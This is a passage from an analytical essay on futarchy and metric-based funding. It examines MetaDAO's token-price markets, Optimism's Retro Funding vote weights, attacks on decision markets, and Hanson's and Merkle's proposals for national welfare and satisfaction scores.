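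Supporters can also manipulate a rule that pays for the gap between two forecasts. A supporter can widen a project's gap by selling its "not funded" contracts to lower their price. If the project then wins, the exchange cancels those trades under the usual rules of a decision market, so the manipulation costs the supporter nothing. With only $70,000 of trading and a $100,000 prize, this would not have taken much money. Geer mentions no such manipulation, but says future markets need stronger protection against insider bias.

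The Foundation planned a second market for 11–15 August, with two grants of $400,000, but it seems never to have run. In a report on 10 September, Geer described only the first market and wrote of continuing to test the idea. In an update at the end of that month, Walsh listed Morpho's grant as the only one a market had allocated.

### Letting voters weight the metrics

Optimism's Retro Funding pays projects for work they have already done, so it needs no forecasts. In its fourth round, the organisers scored 230 projects on 16 activity metrics. Voters chose and weighted the metrics, and a formula then divided 10 million OP among the projects. In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone analysed the 108 ballots and found that the median voter used five metrics. Gas fees, which a project's users pay for transactions, received the largest weight, at 19%.

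The weights strongly affected how the money was divided. Under the actual vote, a project at the edge of the top 10% received about nine times as much as the median project. About a quarter of voters put nearly half their weight on gas fees, and if everyone had voted as they did, the ratio would have been 16 to 1. If everyone had voted like those who preferred logarithmic scales, which compress large differences, it would have been 6 to 1.

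In a survey of 38 voters before the round, 39% preferred to reward the quality of contributions to the network and 16% preferred growth. Yet growth metrics such as fees and transaction counts received 41% of the final weight, and network quality metrics received 9%. The voters who weren't surveyed may have had different views. Cervone also suggests that the quality metrics were weak, since proposed measures of efficiency and novelty had not made the final list and so voters couldn't give them weight. If projects later compete on fees and transaction counts, they could neglect the omitted qualities, as in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. This would be an extremal failure, though one round of voting can't show whether it has happened.

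For user metrics, voters' choices did match the survey. They gave 35% of the weight to measures of user quality and 15% to user growth. The metric most closely correlated with the final payments was the number of monthly active users whose accounts passed a trust test. Cervone thinks this metric is probably among the hardest to game.

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) examines the voting and finds significant shortcomings in how the programme allocates money. It recommends a rule under which no voter can gain by misstating their preferences. If the formula averaged the ballots, for example, a voter who wanted gas fees to have a weight of 30% and expected the average to be 19% would do better to vote for 100%. With 108 voters, voting for 100% instead of 30% would raise the average by about 0.65 percentage points and redirect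 about 65,000 OP, five times what the median project received.

The recommended rule, a "moving phantoms" mechanism, works more like a median. It adds artificial ballots to the real ones, takes the middle value for each item, and shifts the artificial ballots until the middle values add up to 100%. Raising a vote that is already above the middle value does not change the result.

This deals with voters who game the weights but not with projects that game the metrics. At a weight of 19%, gas fees determined how about 1.9 million OP was divided. A project that raised total fees by 1% by sending transactions to itself would gain about 19,000 OP, more than the median project's entire payment of 13,000. This is profitable whenever the tokens are worth more than the fees. Logarithmic scales reduce the reward for inflating fees but create a reward for splitting a project. On a base-10 scale, a project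 with $1 million in fees scores 6, while two projects with $500,000 each score 5.7 apiece, or 11.4 in total. Projects in the fourth round couldn't know the weights in advance, because voters chose them after the activity took place, but applicants to any later round that uses similar metrics can look up the published ballots.

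## Token price as the metric

In asset futarchy, the metric M is the price of an organisation's own traded token, so no website has to compile it. A proposal passes if traders value the token more highly with the proposal than without it. Most organisations that decide this way are DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which rely partly on blockchain programs to hold their money and carry out their decisions.

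### Tokens that count only if a proposal passes

Temporal's *Futarchy as Trustless Joint Ownership* explains the mechanism with a DAO whose token is called ABC.

1. A trader deposits one ABC and receives one pABC and one fABC, for "pass" and "fail". A deposited dollar becomes one pUSD and one fUSD. The trader can turn a matching pair back into the original at any time.
2. Traders exchange pABC for pUSD in one market and fABC for fUSD in another.
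3. At the end of the trading period, the program compares the average prices in the two markets. It carries out the proposal if the pass price is high enough.
4. After a pass, pABC becomes ABC, pUSD becomes dollars and the "fail" tokens become worthless. After a rejection, the reverse happens.

Suppose a trader deposits 100 ABC, worth $1 each, and sells the pABC for 103 pUSD. If the proposal passes, the trader has $103 and no ABC. If it fails, the 103 pUSD are worthless, but the trader's 100 fABC turn back into 100 ABC.

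MetaDAO runs such markets on the Solana blockchain and also governs itself by them. Its default trading period is three days, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. Proposers must supply a minimum amount of money for others to trade against, and the program limits how fast the price used in the average can move. Even without that limit, an hour at $1.50 instead of $1 would raise a 72-hour average by only 0.7%. But the average weights early and late prices equally, as Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* notes, so it includes the early prices, which are most exposed to decision selection bias.

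The pass price must also exceed the fail price by a threshold, which is 3% in the example in Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. The threshold stops proposals from passing because of a random price difference, but it also blocks good proposals with small effects. In a DAO worth $100 million, a $100,000 grant that brought in $1 million would raise the token's value by 0.9%, so a 3% threshold would reject it. Blockworks notes that many decisions are too small to move a token's price.

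### What the price includes

Token price has several advantages over the activity counts that Optimism and the Uniswap Foundation used. It is always available, so nobody has to wait 84 days for a result. Traders also risk real money. Settlement needs no measurement, because the contracts convert into the token. That rules out mistakes like the one over Rocket Pool, whose deposits could never have counted under the contest's definition. A general rise in crypto prices also distorts the result less than it distorts TVL, because it raises the pass and fail prices together.

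Asset futarchy can also protect small holders from large ones. In Temporal's example, Bob owns most of the ABC tokens and proposes to send the whole treasury to himself. Suppose there are 10 million tokens, the treasury holds $10 million and Bob has 6 million of the tokens. He would win an ordinary token vote. In the market, the other holders will sell him all their pABC because they know ABC will be worth nothing if he succeeds. To keep the pass price above $1, he must buy 4 million tokens for at least $4 million. He then collects $10 million, so he ends up with at best the $6 million he started with. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* similarly argues that the system protects minority holders, since they can also use it to force a DAO to return its money.

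The token price leaves out the interests of most people who don't hold the token. Alea Research points out that adopting this metric in advance removes the half of futarchy in which people vote on the metric. Suppose a DAO that runs an exchange could raise its fees, earning holders $2 million and costing users $3 million. The pass price would go up, because users' losses affect it only if they drive users away, and the $2 million already allows for that. Harm to people who neither use the exchange nor own the token affects the price only if it leads to lawsuits or lost business.

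The price can reflect the distant future, because today's buyers care what later buyers will pay, but only as far as traders can learn about it within three days. Later buyers may also pay for things that have little to do with the organisation's work. In late July 2026, MetaDAO's token, META, reached $7.20 after the Korean exchange Upbit listed it, then fell below $5 the same day, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. If traders expected a proposal to cause a similar spike, they would pay extra for pass tokens in the hope of selling during it.

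The difference between metric and goal may therefore be small if the goal G is the wealth of token holders, but it would be large for the grant fund, whose backers want a network that people find useful. For example, a tool that stops users from sending money to the wrong address would score well on token price only if traders expected it to attract buyers for the token.

### Five attacks

A proposer may be able to pass a bad proposal even if the only goal is to enrich holders. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum, describes five ways to do this. In its examples, the token is worth $1 without the proposal, and the proposal passes if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price.

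The first proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a distribution partnership with a wallet provider, which would cost $180,000 to deliver. If the DAO pays and the proposer does nothing, the token will be worth $0.99. The proposer offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02, so it loses 3 cents on each if it skips the work. If sceptics sell it 4 million tokens, skipping the work loses it $120,000, which is $60,000 less than the cost of delivering. If they sell it 10 million, skipping would lose it $300,000, so it delivers, as it would for any number above 6 million.

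This arithmetic is right if the finished work makes the token worth the full $1.02. A payment of $300,000 that lowers the price by 1% implies a DAO worth $30 million, so the work would have to be worth about $900,000, or five times its cost. If it were worth less, the proposer would lose money on the tokens even after delivering. The attack also ties up more than $4 million. When the attack succeeds, pass tokens trade at $1.02 but turn into tokens worth $0.99, so the price overstates their value. Suing the proposer doesn't help if the proposal's terms left delivery to the proposer's discretion.

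In the second example, a proposer requests $1 million for consulting work that the DAO doesn't need. The fair pass price is $0.98, so the proposer loses 4 cents on each token bought to hold the price at $1.02, and still profits unless sceptics sell more than 25 million tokens. If the 2% loss comes entirely from the payment, the DAO is worth $50 million, and holders would have to sell more than half of all its tokens to make the transfer unprofitable. The threshold would be a fifth of all tokens for a transfer of 0.5% of the DAO's value, and five-sixths for a transfer of 10%.

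Bob's raid fails because everyone wants to sell. A modest transfer leads to much less selling, since a holder who expects the token to double won't give it up at $1.02 to avoid a 2% loss. The price is again wrong, and many who know this keep their tokens. However, such a holder could sell at $1.02 and buy back at about $0.98 after the proposal passed, when the proposer no longer had a reason to support the price. The attack therefore relies on holders who don't think of this or don't trust the price to fall. Letting people who own no tokens bet against the proposal would add sellers, though they would take a large risk if the consultants turned out to be good.

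The third attack exploits decision selection bias. Suppose a proposal would spend $600,000 on a campaign that is worth $1.2 million to holders if it includes a joint promotion with a major exchange, and $100,000 otherwise. With a 20% chance of the promotion, the campaign loses $280,000 on average, which would put the pass price at about $0.991. But if the proposal passes only when the promotion comes through, pass tokens are worth $1.02, because the campaign then gains $600,000.

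With these figures, the pass price only just reaches the threshold, so even a small chance of passing without the promotion would make the proposal fail. The author acknowledges that the calculation overstates the effect. If the campaign were worth $1.5 million with the promotion, the attack would have some margin. It would still lose $220,000 on average, but the pass price would reach $1.02 even if the promotion were absent in about one in five cases where the proposal passed.

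Here, the price correctly reflects the token's value in the cases where the proposal passes, but the rule wrongly treats it as the effect of passing. The DAO gains if the news arrives in time and only the good version passes. It loses if the early prices push the average above the threshold and the promotion then doesn't happen. Well-informed traders may add to the bias by buying pass tokens while they are cheap and placing orders to sell near the threshold, which the pass price will probably cross before the proposal is approved. Settling bets only on randomly decided cases would remove the bias, but with the drawbacks already described.

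The fourth proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading-support package worth only $150,000 and deliberately keeps the details vague, calling them confidential. A sceptic who sells a million pass tokens at $1.02 gains $26,000 if the package is as bad as it looks (a fair price of $0.994) but loses $60,000 if it is secretly excellent (a fair price of $1.08). If the sceptic puts the chance of the excellent version at 40%, selling has an expected loss of $8,400. Vagueness isn't clear evidence of a bad proposal, because a proposer with a good one may hide the details to buy pass tokens cheaply first.

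The sums are correct, but a sceptic with those beliefs values a pass token at about $1.028 on average, and so should want the proposal to pass. The figures imply a DAO worth $100 million, so the excellent version would have to add $8 million after costs. If it added only $3 million, selling would be profitable unless the sceptic thought the excellent version at least 72% likely. The price does not match what the proposal is worth, though it may fairly reflect what outsiders can know.

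The fifth proposer, a firm that supplies the DAO's token market with money to trade against, asks for a $500,000 renewal grant that is worth only $100,000 to the DAO, and threatens to withdraw its money and support if refused. The threat lowers the fail price to $0.965, so the proposal needs a pass price of only $0.984. Pass tokens are worth $0.99, so it passes. Both prices are correct. Paying may even be the better choice in this case, but a DAO known to pay will receive more threats. The author argues that the DAO would need a credible rule for refusing threats, which is incompatible with always choosing the option with the higher price. However, for the proposal to pass with a pass price of $0.99, the firm must be able to destroy almost 3% of the DAO's value.

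A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup* describes a cheaper tactic, which is to manipulate only the fail market. In the consulting example, the proposer could sell fail tokens until their price dropped from $1 to $0.96. The pass price of $0.98 would then clear the threshold without any support, and the proposer would lose money only if the attack failed. The Uniswap Foundation's trial was also vulnerable to this tactic.

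The source describing the five attacks concludes that asset futarchy needs reviewers who can reject such proposals, and that those reviewers could let their own bad proposals through.

### Would holders punish extraction?

A commenter on the post argues that the examples understate how much extraction would lower the token's price. Once a DAO has paid out 2% of its value for nothing, holders will expect it to happen again and will value the token at much less than $0.98. The commenter describes someone who asked Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service, for a developer job at above-market pay when no position was open. The direct cost might have been 1 or 2% of the token's value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the proposal had passed.

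In the consulting example, suppose sceptics sell 10 million tokens. Increasing the discount from 2% to 5% raises the proposer's loss from $400,000 to $700,000, but the attack is still profitable. A 10% discount raises the loss to $1.2 million, which makes the attack unprofitable. The discount works better against the threat, because a pass price of $0.95 is well below the $0.984 that the threat requires.

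The author asks how one payment would cause the next, when the rule tests each proposal separately against the same threshold. If a proposal's passing only shows that the DAO was already easy to exploit, the larger discount is itself decision selection bias. The commenter replies that the bias then protects the DAO. The author agrees, but adds that this protection depends on leaving the bias in place for other proposers to exploit. A discount also doesn't make every holder sell, since one who expects the price to double may hold through a 10% loss as well as a 2% one.

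The author also doubts that passing one bad proposal is evidence that another will pass. This is the weaker part of the answer, because the token will have the same holders and the same thin market when the next proposal comes up. But the commenter's evidence is one person's account of how they would trade, and whether the consulting attack is profitable depends on the size of the discount.

### MetaDAO's record

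MetaDAO has used asset futarchy since November 2023. Most information about its record comes from MetaDAO or from companies in the same industry. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs, including MetaDAO, up to about March 2025. MetaDAO has since listed Galaxy as one of the firms it engages to trade its token. Sanctum, a Solana staking company, attracted 1,648 participants to four decisions, though Galaxy warns that many may have been hoping for free tokens. Jito and Drift were more cautious and kept ordinary voting alongside the markets, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*.

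The decisions have covered fundraising, pay, new products and the token supply. Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* reports an early one, in February 2024, about an offer from the investment firm Pantera to buy tokens. The next month, a proposal led MetaDAO to destroy 970,000 of its million tokens, all from its treasury. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* describes a token burn that passed against the team's wishes and a market decision that liquidated the treasury of another organisation, mtnCapital.

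Token price works best as a metric in a liquidation. If a DAO holds $1 in cash for every token and the token trades at 80 cents, holders gain 25% by closing it down, and the gain is easy to check. An adviser's value is much harder to judge from the price. MetaDAO's market approved paying Hanson 0.1% of its tokens for advice. With a 3% threshold for approval, the prices would have implied that he was worth about 30 times his fee. Traders may have believed that, but the price gap could also have come from enthusiasm or a few large orders.

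The markets were small enough for that. Galaxy reports $2.26 million of trading between May 2024 and early 2025, with about 246 trades per decision at $219 per trade, or roughly $54,000 per decision. If sceptics had sold $54,000 of pass tokens to a proposer who was overpaying by 4 cents a token, the proposer would have lost only about $2,100. A large transfer would attract more opposition, but not always enough. A comment on *Votes as buy orders* points out that if a proposal seems almost certain to fail, nobody earns anything by committing money against it, so we should expect some such proposals to pass.

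The best-known attempt at manipulation failed. Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, proposed to buy $50,000 of META from the treasury at below the market price and put $250,000 into the pass market to force the proposal through. MetaDAO's founders tell the story in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, and a speaker repeats it in *What is Futarchy?*, also from Solana Compass. Other traders evidently traded against him, even though $250,000 was large for the market at that time. But because the proposal failed, the rules would have returned his money, so the attempt cost him little and didn't deter anyone who stood to gain more.

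Trading in proposals grew from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. The number of organisations that had launched on MetaDAO rose from two to eight. MetaDAO had also introduced a new exchange that lends part of the money in a token's ordinary trading pool to that token's decision markets, which makes their prices harder to move. MetaDAO's revenue then fell by almost 80% to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Blockworks Research reported in July that another company, Umia, was copying the model for Ethereum but had not yet confirmed raising money for a project.

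MetaDAO has changed its token rules too. The original rules capped the supply at one million. A later proposal replaced each token with 1,000 new ones and allowed future proposals to create more without limit, so holders now depend on the decision markets to protect them from dilution.

MetaDAO's disclosure filing, published as Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, says that markets make all decisions and that no individual has a privileged role. Blockworks checks the filing only for completeness. The filing also describes a shared account, directed by MetaDAO's service company, that can remove or cancel proposals and upgrade the program. Using the account requires three signatures, out of six according to one part of the filing and five according to another. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually.

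For now, MetaDAO has the trusted gatekeeper that the Ethereum Research post calls for, so its record can't show how asset futarchy would work without one. The filing also reports no exploits up to 6 May 2026, but that entry covers incidents such as token theft or abuse of the code that creates tokens, not wasteful proposals that passed under the rules.

It is even harder to tell whether the markets chose well. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) finds that MetaDAO largely meets a set of principles for good governance, but this is a judgement of its procedures, not its decisions. The system is meant to raise the price of its token, META, but the price doesn't show whether the decisions were good, because nobody knows what META would have been worth under ordinary voting. Pine Analytics reports that META rose more than fivefold on news of the new exchange, and by July 2026 it was 56%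 below its October high.

### A simulation with VitaDAO's past votes

In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina (2025) examined whether futarchy would have changed the decisions of VitaDAO, which funds longevity research. They avoided token price because the tokens of young science DAOs trade thinly and follow sentiment in the wider crypto market. For each of ten past proposals, they chose a specific measure, such as the money raised or whether a company was founded, and estimated its value with and without the proposal. No traders took part. In all ten cases, VitaDAO's token holders had chosen the option with the higher estimate.

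The exercise tests agreement with past votes and can't show that either method leads to better outcomes. Agreement was also hard to avoid because Weidener and Shilina, who are active in this community, already knew the votes and results when they set the estimates, and they used only proposals with documented outcomes. When a proposal had led to a new company, they scored the outcome 1 with the proposal and 0 without it. All four proposals they describe in detail had passed.

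They also checked whether the result held when they changed the estimates for rejection by 20%. But this has no effect on an estimate of zero, and in a fundraising case it moved the lower figure only from $0.5 million to at most $0.6 million, compared with a higher figure of $4 million. The simulation scored a proposal to fund a company called Fission Pharma 1 against 0, though the proposal had passed with only 51.6% of the vote.

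## National welfare and satisfaction scores as the metric

Weidener and Shilina chose a different measure for each of VitaDAO's proposals. Hanson designed futarchy for whole countries and, in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, recommends one standard measure for nearly all large decisions. Token price can't be that measure, because a country has no token.

### From GDP to GDP+

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) made the original proposal, which would start with GDP, the market value of what a country produces, as the metric. Elected representatives would then improve on it, and their only job would be to define the measure and oversee the agencies that calculate it after the fact. The improved measure, which Hanson calls GDP+, could include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness, and could give some weight to foreigners and animals.

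A simple GDP+ takes the square root of each year's GDP and averages it over all future years, discounting by a few per cent a year. A slightly more detailed version adds up the square roots of the GDP of separate groups, divided by region, age, income or ethnicity. Suppose two equally populous regions produce $100 billion and $25 billion. Measured in billions, their outputs have square roots of 10 and 5. Raising the total by one point takes $21 billion of extra output in the rich region but only $11 billion in the poor one. The total also depends on how representatives divide the groups. If they split the rich region into halves that produce $50 billion each, its contribution rises from 10 to 14.1 even though nobody is better off.

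A small change in the discount rate can decide whether a policy passes. Lizka V (2021), in *Issues with futarchy*, a list of objections compiled at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, imagines a policy that raises welfare for 20 years and then ruins it for 100. Lizka V expects it to pass because few traders are patient enough to bet on the distant loss. Even perfectly patient traders might approve it, depending on the discount rate. If the policy adds one point a year for 20 years and then subtracts one point a year for 100, it lowers the discounted average by 0.06 points at a rate of 3% and narrowly fails. At 5%, it raises the average by 0.29 points and passes. Hanson, in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, later suggested putting perhaps 30% of the weight on a distant goal, such as the date when a million people live in space. That goal came 18th out of 32 in a poll he describes in *Seek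 What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*.

Most decisions are too small to affect a national measure noticeably. A stadium worth $50 million a year would change the output of a $10 trillion economy by 0.0005%, which no market price could reflect. Hanson proposes that the national market approve general policies that pass such decisions to narrower markets. A stadium policy might allow any stadium that traders expect to raise regional welfare, or to make a profit. A defence policy might use the chance of deterring or winning a war as its measure. Each narrower measure differs from the real goal in its own way. A stadium's profit, for example, leaves out the traffic that its neighbours put up with.

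His example for a central bank shows how easily such a formula can go wrong. For each of the next 40 quarters it takes the growth rate, subtracts unemployment and inflation, and subtracts a further amount for changes in policy settings. Leave out the last term and weight the others equally:

| | Growth | Unemployment | Inflation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quarter | 2% | 5% | 2% | −5 |
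| Depression with falling prices | −3% | 12% | −12% | −3 |

The depression scores better because the formula counts every fall in inflation as an improvement, even below zero. Hanson meant the formula only as an illustration. Subtracting inflation's distance from 2% would fix it, but someone has to notice the fault before the market acts on it.

### From regressions to markets

Hanson's case for starting with GDP builds on what economists already do:

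1. Economists recommend policies that statistical studies suggest will raise GDP.
2. Traders can read the same studies. A persuasive study should persuade them, and if they disagree with one, they probably have good reasons.
3. Market estimates are therefore probably no less accurate than a typical study.
4. Anyone willing to act on the study should be willing to act on the market estimate, and more willing still if the market forecasts something better than GDP.

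Decision selection bias weakens the third step, though regressions have trouble with causation too. The fourth step has a larger problem. An economist who finds that a policy raises GDP can still ask whether it makes anyone better off, and drop it if the gain is an accounting trick. Under futarchy, the policy becomes law once market prices clearly show that traders expect it to raise the measure, even if every trader knows the gain is spurious.

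The evidence that GDP tracks welfare also comes mostly from very large differences in GDP. Hanson notes that people in Sweden are on average clearly more satisfied than people in Ethiopia. A market would usually compare policies that change GDP by a fraction of a per cent, and the link could be far weaker over such a narrow range, just as the grant fund's forecasts poorly predicted the order of its finalists.

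Paying for work that was previously unpaid is the standard example of a spurious gain in GDP. If two parents stop minding their own children and pay each other $30,000 a year to mind the other's, GDP rises by $60,000 and the children get no more care. A subsidy for such swaps could easily pass if GDP were the metric. Hanson replies that economists on modest budgets have already explored adding home production and leisure to GDP. If GDP+ already counted each parent's care at $30,000, the swap would not raise it. However, an agency would have to estimate how much unpaid care people provide, probably by asking them.

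Lizka V offers a cruder example, a law that makes people spend an hour a day giving each other $100 bills. As described, the law would not raise GDP, because GDP counts production and a gift of money produces nothing. It might raise GDP if each payment bought some token service.

### Adding everything that matters

Hanson argues that the welfare measure should include every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even those that can only be measured noisily. He considers the objection that teachers paid by test scores neglect whatever the tests miss, so a flat salary can be better. He thinks this happens because teachers dislike risk and can choose where to put effort that nobody sees. Traders are close to indifferent to risk, and their forecasts don't depend on such hidden effort.

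The argument holds if errors in the metric are random. Suppose GDP+ includes the beauty of city centres, as rated by commissions. Random errors in the ratings occur years after the market has chosen a policy, so the choice can't favour policies that will be overrated. (By contrast, the grant fund's forecasts already contained errors when it picked the winners.) Random errors do make the contracts riskier, which may discourage some traders from correcting a price.

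Mayors, builders and the people who draft bills can try to influence the commissions that produce the ratings. Suppose one bill spends $100 million on restoring public squares, which improves both the squares and their ratings by 3 points. Another spends the same amount on tours and receptions for the commissioners, which raises the ratings by 5 points and improves nothing. Accurate traders will put a higher price on the second bill. Before adding a component, representatives therefore need to ask whether a policy can raise its score without improving what it measures, and whether that costs less than a real improvement. A measure's precision is a poor guide to this, so a rough measure that nobody can influence may be safer than an exact one that a ministry controls.

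Leaving the component out is also risky, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimisation tends to use up whatever a metric omits. Lizka V points out that figures such as GDP and life expectancy are hard to falsify but miss much of what people care about, while measures that capture more of it are easier to manipulate.

Hanson gives three replies to the concern that people would manipulate the figures. Much already depends on GDP figures, yet most rich countries seem to keep corruption in them to a tolerable level. The government could also have several agencies measure the same thing and use the median, so if there were five agencies, a cheat would have to corrupt three to control the result. Finally, to bias a decision, a cheat would have to distort the figures only if the decision went one way, and either bet heavily that this would happen or, without alerting the authorities,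 convince wealthy traders that it would.

These replies work best against secret tampering. They don't stop the bill that pays for receptions, because it is public, it affects all the commissions at once, and the distortion happens only if the bill passes. For such cases, Hanson would bar markets from approving proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. A court would have to decide whether a hospitality budget makes such a change.

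### Who writes the formula

Buterin mentions lobbying over the metric, which could go as far as writing a policy into the formula. A group that wants a road could persuade representatives to add a term that takes a large positive value if the government builds the road. Traders would then have to agree that the road raises measured welfare. Hanson suggests letting courts strike down such terms, and otherwise relies on the public to treat them as scandalous. He says that at worst the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

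Less blatant cases would be hard for a court to judge. In *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*, Hanson reports that seven of the 32 outcomes in his poll were plausibly strategies for achieving others on the list. Lizka V adds that including related components, such as GDP and the poverty rate, could count the same value twice.

To guard against honest mistakes in the welfare formula, Hanson proposes a second market that can veto proposals. A proposal that would raise welfare under today's definition still fails if traders clearly expect it to lower welfare under the definition representatives will use after a delay, perhaps a year. A trader who saw that the central-bank formula rewarded depressions could bet that representatives would correct it within that time. The drawback is that representatives who know what changes are coming would gain influence over the veto.

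A footnote in Hanson's paper credits Peter McCluskey with a way to choose the formula in the first place:

1. Representatives choose a range of hypothetical cases, each a choice between two national outcomes.
2. Private groups propose welfare formulas.
3. Traders estimate how often each formula would make the wrong choice, and the one with the lowest expected error rate becomes official.
4. Juries or the legislature later decide a random sample of the cases, which shows how often each formula was wrong.

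A jury shown the two quarters in the table would presumably prefer the ordinary one, so the central-bank formula would get that case wrong. But the test would catch this fault only if the range of cases included a depression with falling prices, and representatives who drew their cases from recent experience might leave it out. A formula that agrees with juries in 98 of 100 cases may still be dangerous, because people who draft bills can look for policies that lead to the other two. If the cases consist of official statistics, jurors also can't tell whether a high satisfaction score reflects contented citizens or a change in the survey question.

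Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* lists a similar method, in which random citizens choose between random packages of statistics and a formula is fitted to their choices. Another option is to let people trade citizenships and to maximise the total price of citizenships, land and other national assets, much as an apartment complex is run to raise its net rents. In Hanson's polls, the elected legislature was the most popular option and market value came second. He also warns against changing the measure often, because each version creates its own set of contracts, which last until agencies have measured everything the contracts refer to.

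Hanson replies to the general charge that futarchy builds Goodhart's law into government by saying that every system has some measure that determines who wins. In a democracy that measure is votes, which politicians also game. This is a fair answer to the idea that a country can avoid the problem by having no formula. But voters can punish a new trick at the next election, while a formula keeps rewarding it until representatives amend the text. Lizka V expects that colleges concerned only with an official ranking would pay people to apply and hire staff who teach one small class.

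### Citizens who score their own year

Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, wants to remove the legislature from the choice of metric. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, proposes that each citizen rate the past year from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The average is the annual collective welfare, A. Traders forecast a longer-term score, W, which for year i is

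W(i) = 0.05 × A(i) + 0.95 × W(i + 1)

A bill passes if, for a week, the forecast of W with the bill stays above the forecast without it. Everyone counts equally, including children, and nobody has to decide how much leisure is worth in dollars. People who have died still count, using a score they chose in advance, which Merkle expects would usually be close to 0.

The policy with 20 good years and 100 bad ones passes at a discount rate of 5%. Catastrophes are a separate problem, because no contract pays out after the end of the world. Suppose a project would raise W from 0.6 to 0.7 but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Counting extinction as 0, its expected score is 0.56, but traders will price it at 0.7 because they can collect only if they survive. Merkle suggests having a committee of experts vote on the danger a month before the project starts. Traders would forecast that vote when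 the government decides on funding. Hanson would have the welfare measure include estimates of the dangers a country has already survived.

Merkle expects citizens simply to report how they feel. Hanson, in *Merkle's Futarchy*, thinks their best strategy is almost surely to answer either 0 or 1. If a citizen answers 0.6 in bad years and 0.7 in good ones, a policy that turns a bad year into a good one adds only 0.1 to the sum of the scores. If the same citizen answered 0 and 1, the policy would add a full point, so traders would give that citizen's good years ten times the weight. If citizens answer this way, the survey becomes a vote on whether life has been good or bad, with each voter choosing where to draw the line. Hanson thinks this might work, but voters would have much to learn.

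### What the system may change about itself

Merkle wants the government to improve its own rules by the same method that it uses to pass laws. The paper is not consistent about where this stops:

| Part of the system | What the market may change |
|---|---|
| The procedure for passing bills | Anything, using the current procedure |
| The president and the Supreme Court | It could choose both |
| Membership | It may admit people if this raises the expected score of existing members |
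| The welfare score | One passage allows a change that would raise the original score; the summary calls the score "unmodifiable" |
| The survey's wording and setting | Merkle says that some of the mechanisms may have to be permanent, without settling which |

Merkle thinks the market would seldom approve a significant change to the score, since the government would then be maximising something else. That depends on which score determines what the contracts pay. Suppose 70% of citizens answer the survey, their scores average 0.60, and a bill tells the pollsters to record everyone else as a 1. The published average rises to 0.72. If contracts pay according to whatever average the pollsters publish, traders will forecast the increase and the bill will pass.

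Repealing the pollsters' bill would then be very hard. A repeal would lower the published average from 0.72 to 0.60, so the market would reject it. A citizen could go to court, but if the market also appoints the judges, the forecast average would be lower for a candidate who would strike down the bill than for one who would uphold it. Hanson calls such changes self-supporting. His own design doesn't let bets change the basic voting and process rules, leaves enforcement to an independent judiciary, and requires agencies to keep calculating every old definition until all the bets that depend on it have paid out. Under that last rule, traders would gain nothing from the bill, because their contracts would still pay 0.60.

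Keeping old definitions doesn't help if the circumstances of the survey change. If a bill moved tax refunds to the week of the survey, and people in a good mood answered 0.63 instead of 0.60, the score would rise under every definition. Merkle's paper warns that the government would have a great incentive to influence the survey's instructions and publicity, and would protect the poll's integrity only if a corrupted poll threatened citizens' lives or well-being. One suggested remedy is to have traders forecast whether anyone has corrupted the market or the vote, and to subtract the answer from the score. Someone would then have to settle that question honestly, which adds another measurement to protect.

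In Merkle's nightmare scenario, a government stimulates the pleasure centres of its citizens' brains, leaving them in permanent bliss, so they always answer 1, the top score, on the satisfaction survey. The failure comes from treating satisfaction as the whole goal, and an audit of the survey would not detect it because the answers would be sincere.

### Survey answers as a target

People may answer a satisfaction survey differently once the result matters. In *Questions about Futarchy*, Gelman (2005) asks why Hanson didn't use a happiness poll instead of GDP, then suggests that opponents of the government might call themselves unhappy to make a political point. Gelman, a statistician, notes that Joe Bafumi found such patterns in people's reports of their own finances. If politics affects answers about money, which people can check against a bank statement, it could easily affect how they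 rate their whole year. In a reply below the post, a commenter writing as Hanson accepts that happiness surveys could have this problem. Bafumi's finding doesn't show how large the effect would be if the answers determined laws.

Strategic answers could distort the average a lot, because citizens lose nothing by threatening to give a low score. Suppose a new railway would raise the scores of 90% of citizens by 0.1 each. The other 10% announce that they will answer 0 every year if the government builds it and 1 if it doesn't. If traders believe them, they will expect the railway to add 0.09 to the average and subtract 0.10, so the market will reject it. The 10% will have judged a policy and used the survey to veto it, although Merkle hoped to free citizens from having to judge policies.

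Lizka V describes ways for outsiders to shift the answers. A social media campaign could change what people mean by doing "well". If people began rating an ordinary life 7 instead of 5 on a ten-point scale, the average could rise by up to two points without any change in their lives. Outsiders might also influence who answers. If half of the citizens would answer 0.4 and half 0.8, the average is 0.60, but it rises to 0.67 if half of the dissatisfied citizens stop responding. Hanson's GDP+ could also include happiness, which would give it the same weakness in proportion to the weight happiness gets.

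Hanson is more comfortable with metrics that reflect an organisation's purpose, such as how many people attend a conference, or how many people a charity helps and by how much. For the grant fund, a similar metric might be how many people still use a project a year later. A project could inflate that number with fake accounts, but not by changing how people interpret a question.

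## Designing the metric and limiting the pressure on it

A count of people who still use a project after a year would suit the grant fund better than deposits, but it would still leave things out, and projects could inflate it. The fund therefore has to decide how much money should depend on the metric. Economists have studied the same decision for employers who pay workers based on a measure that captures only part of the job.

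### How strongly to reward an imperfect metric

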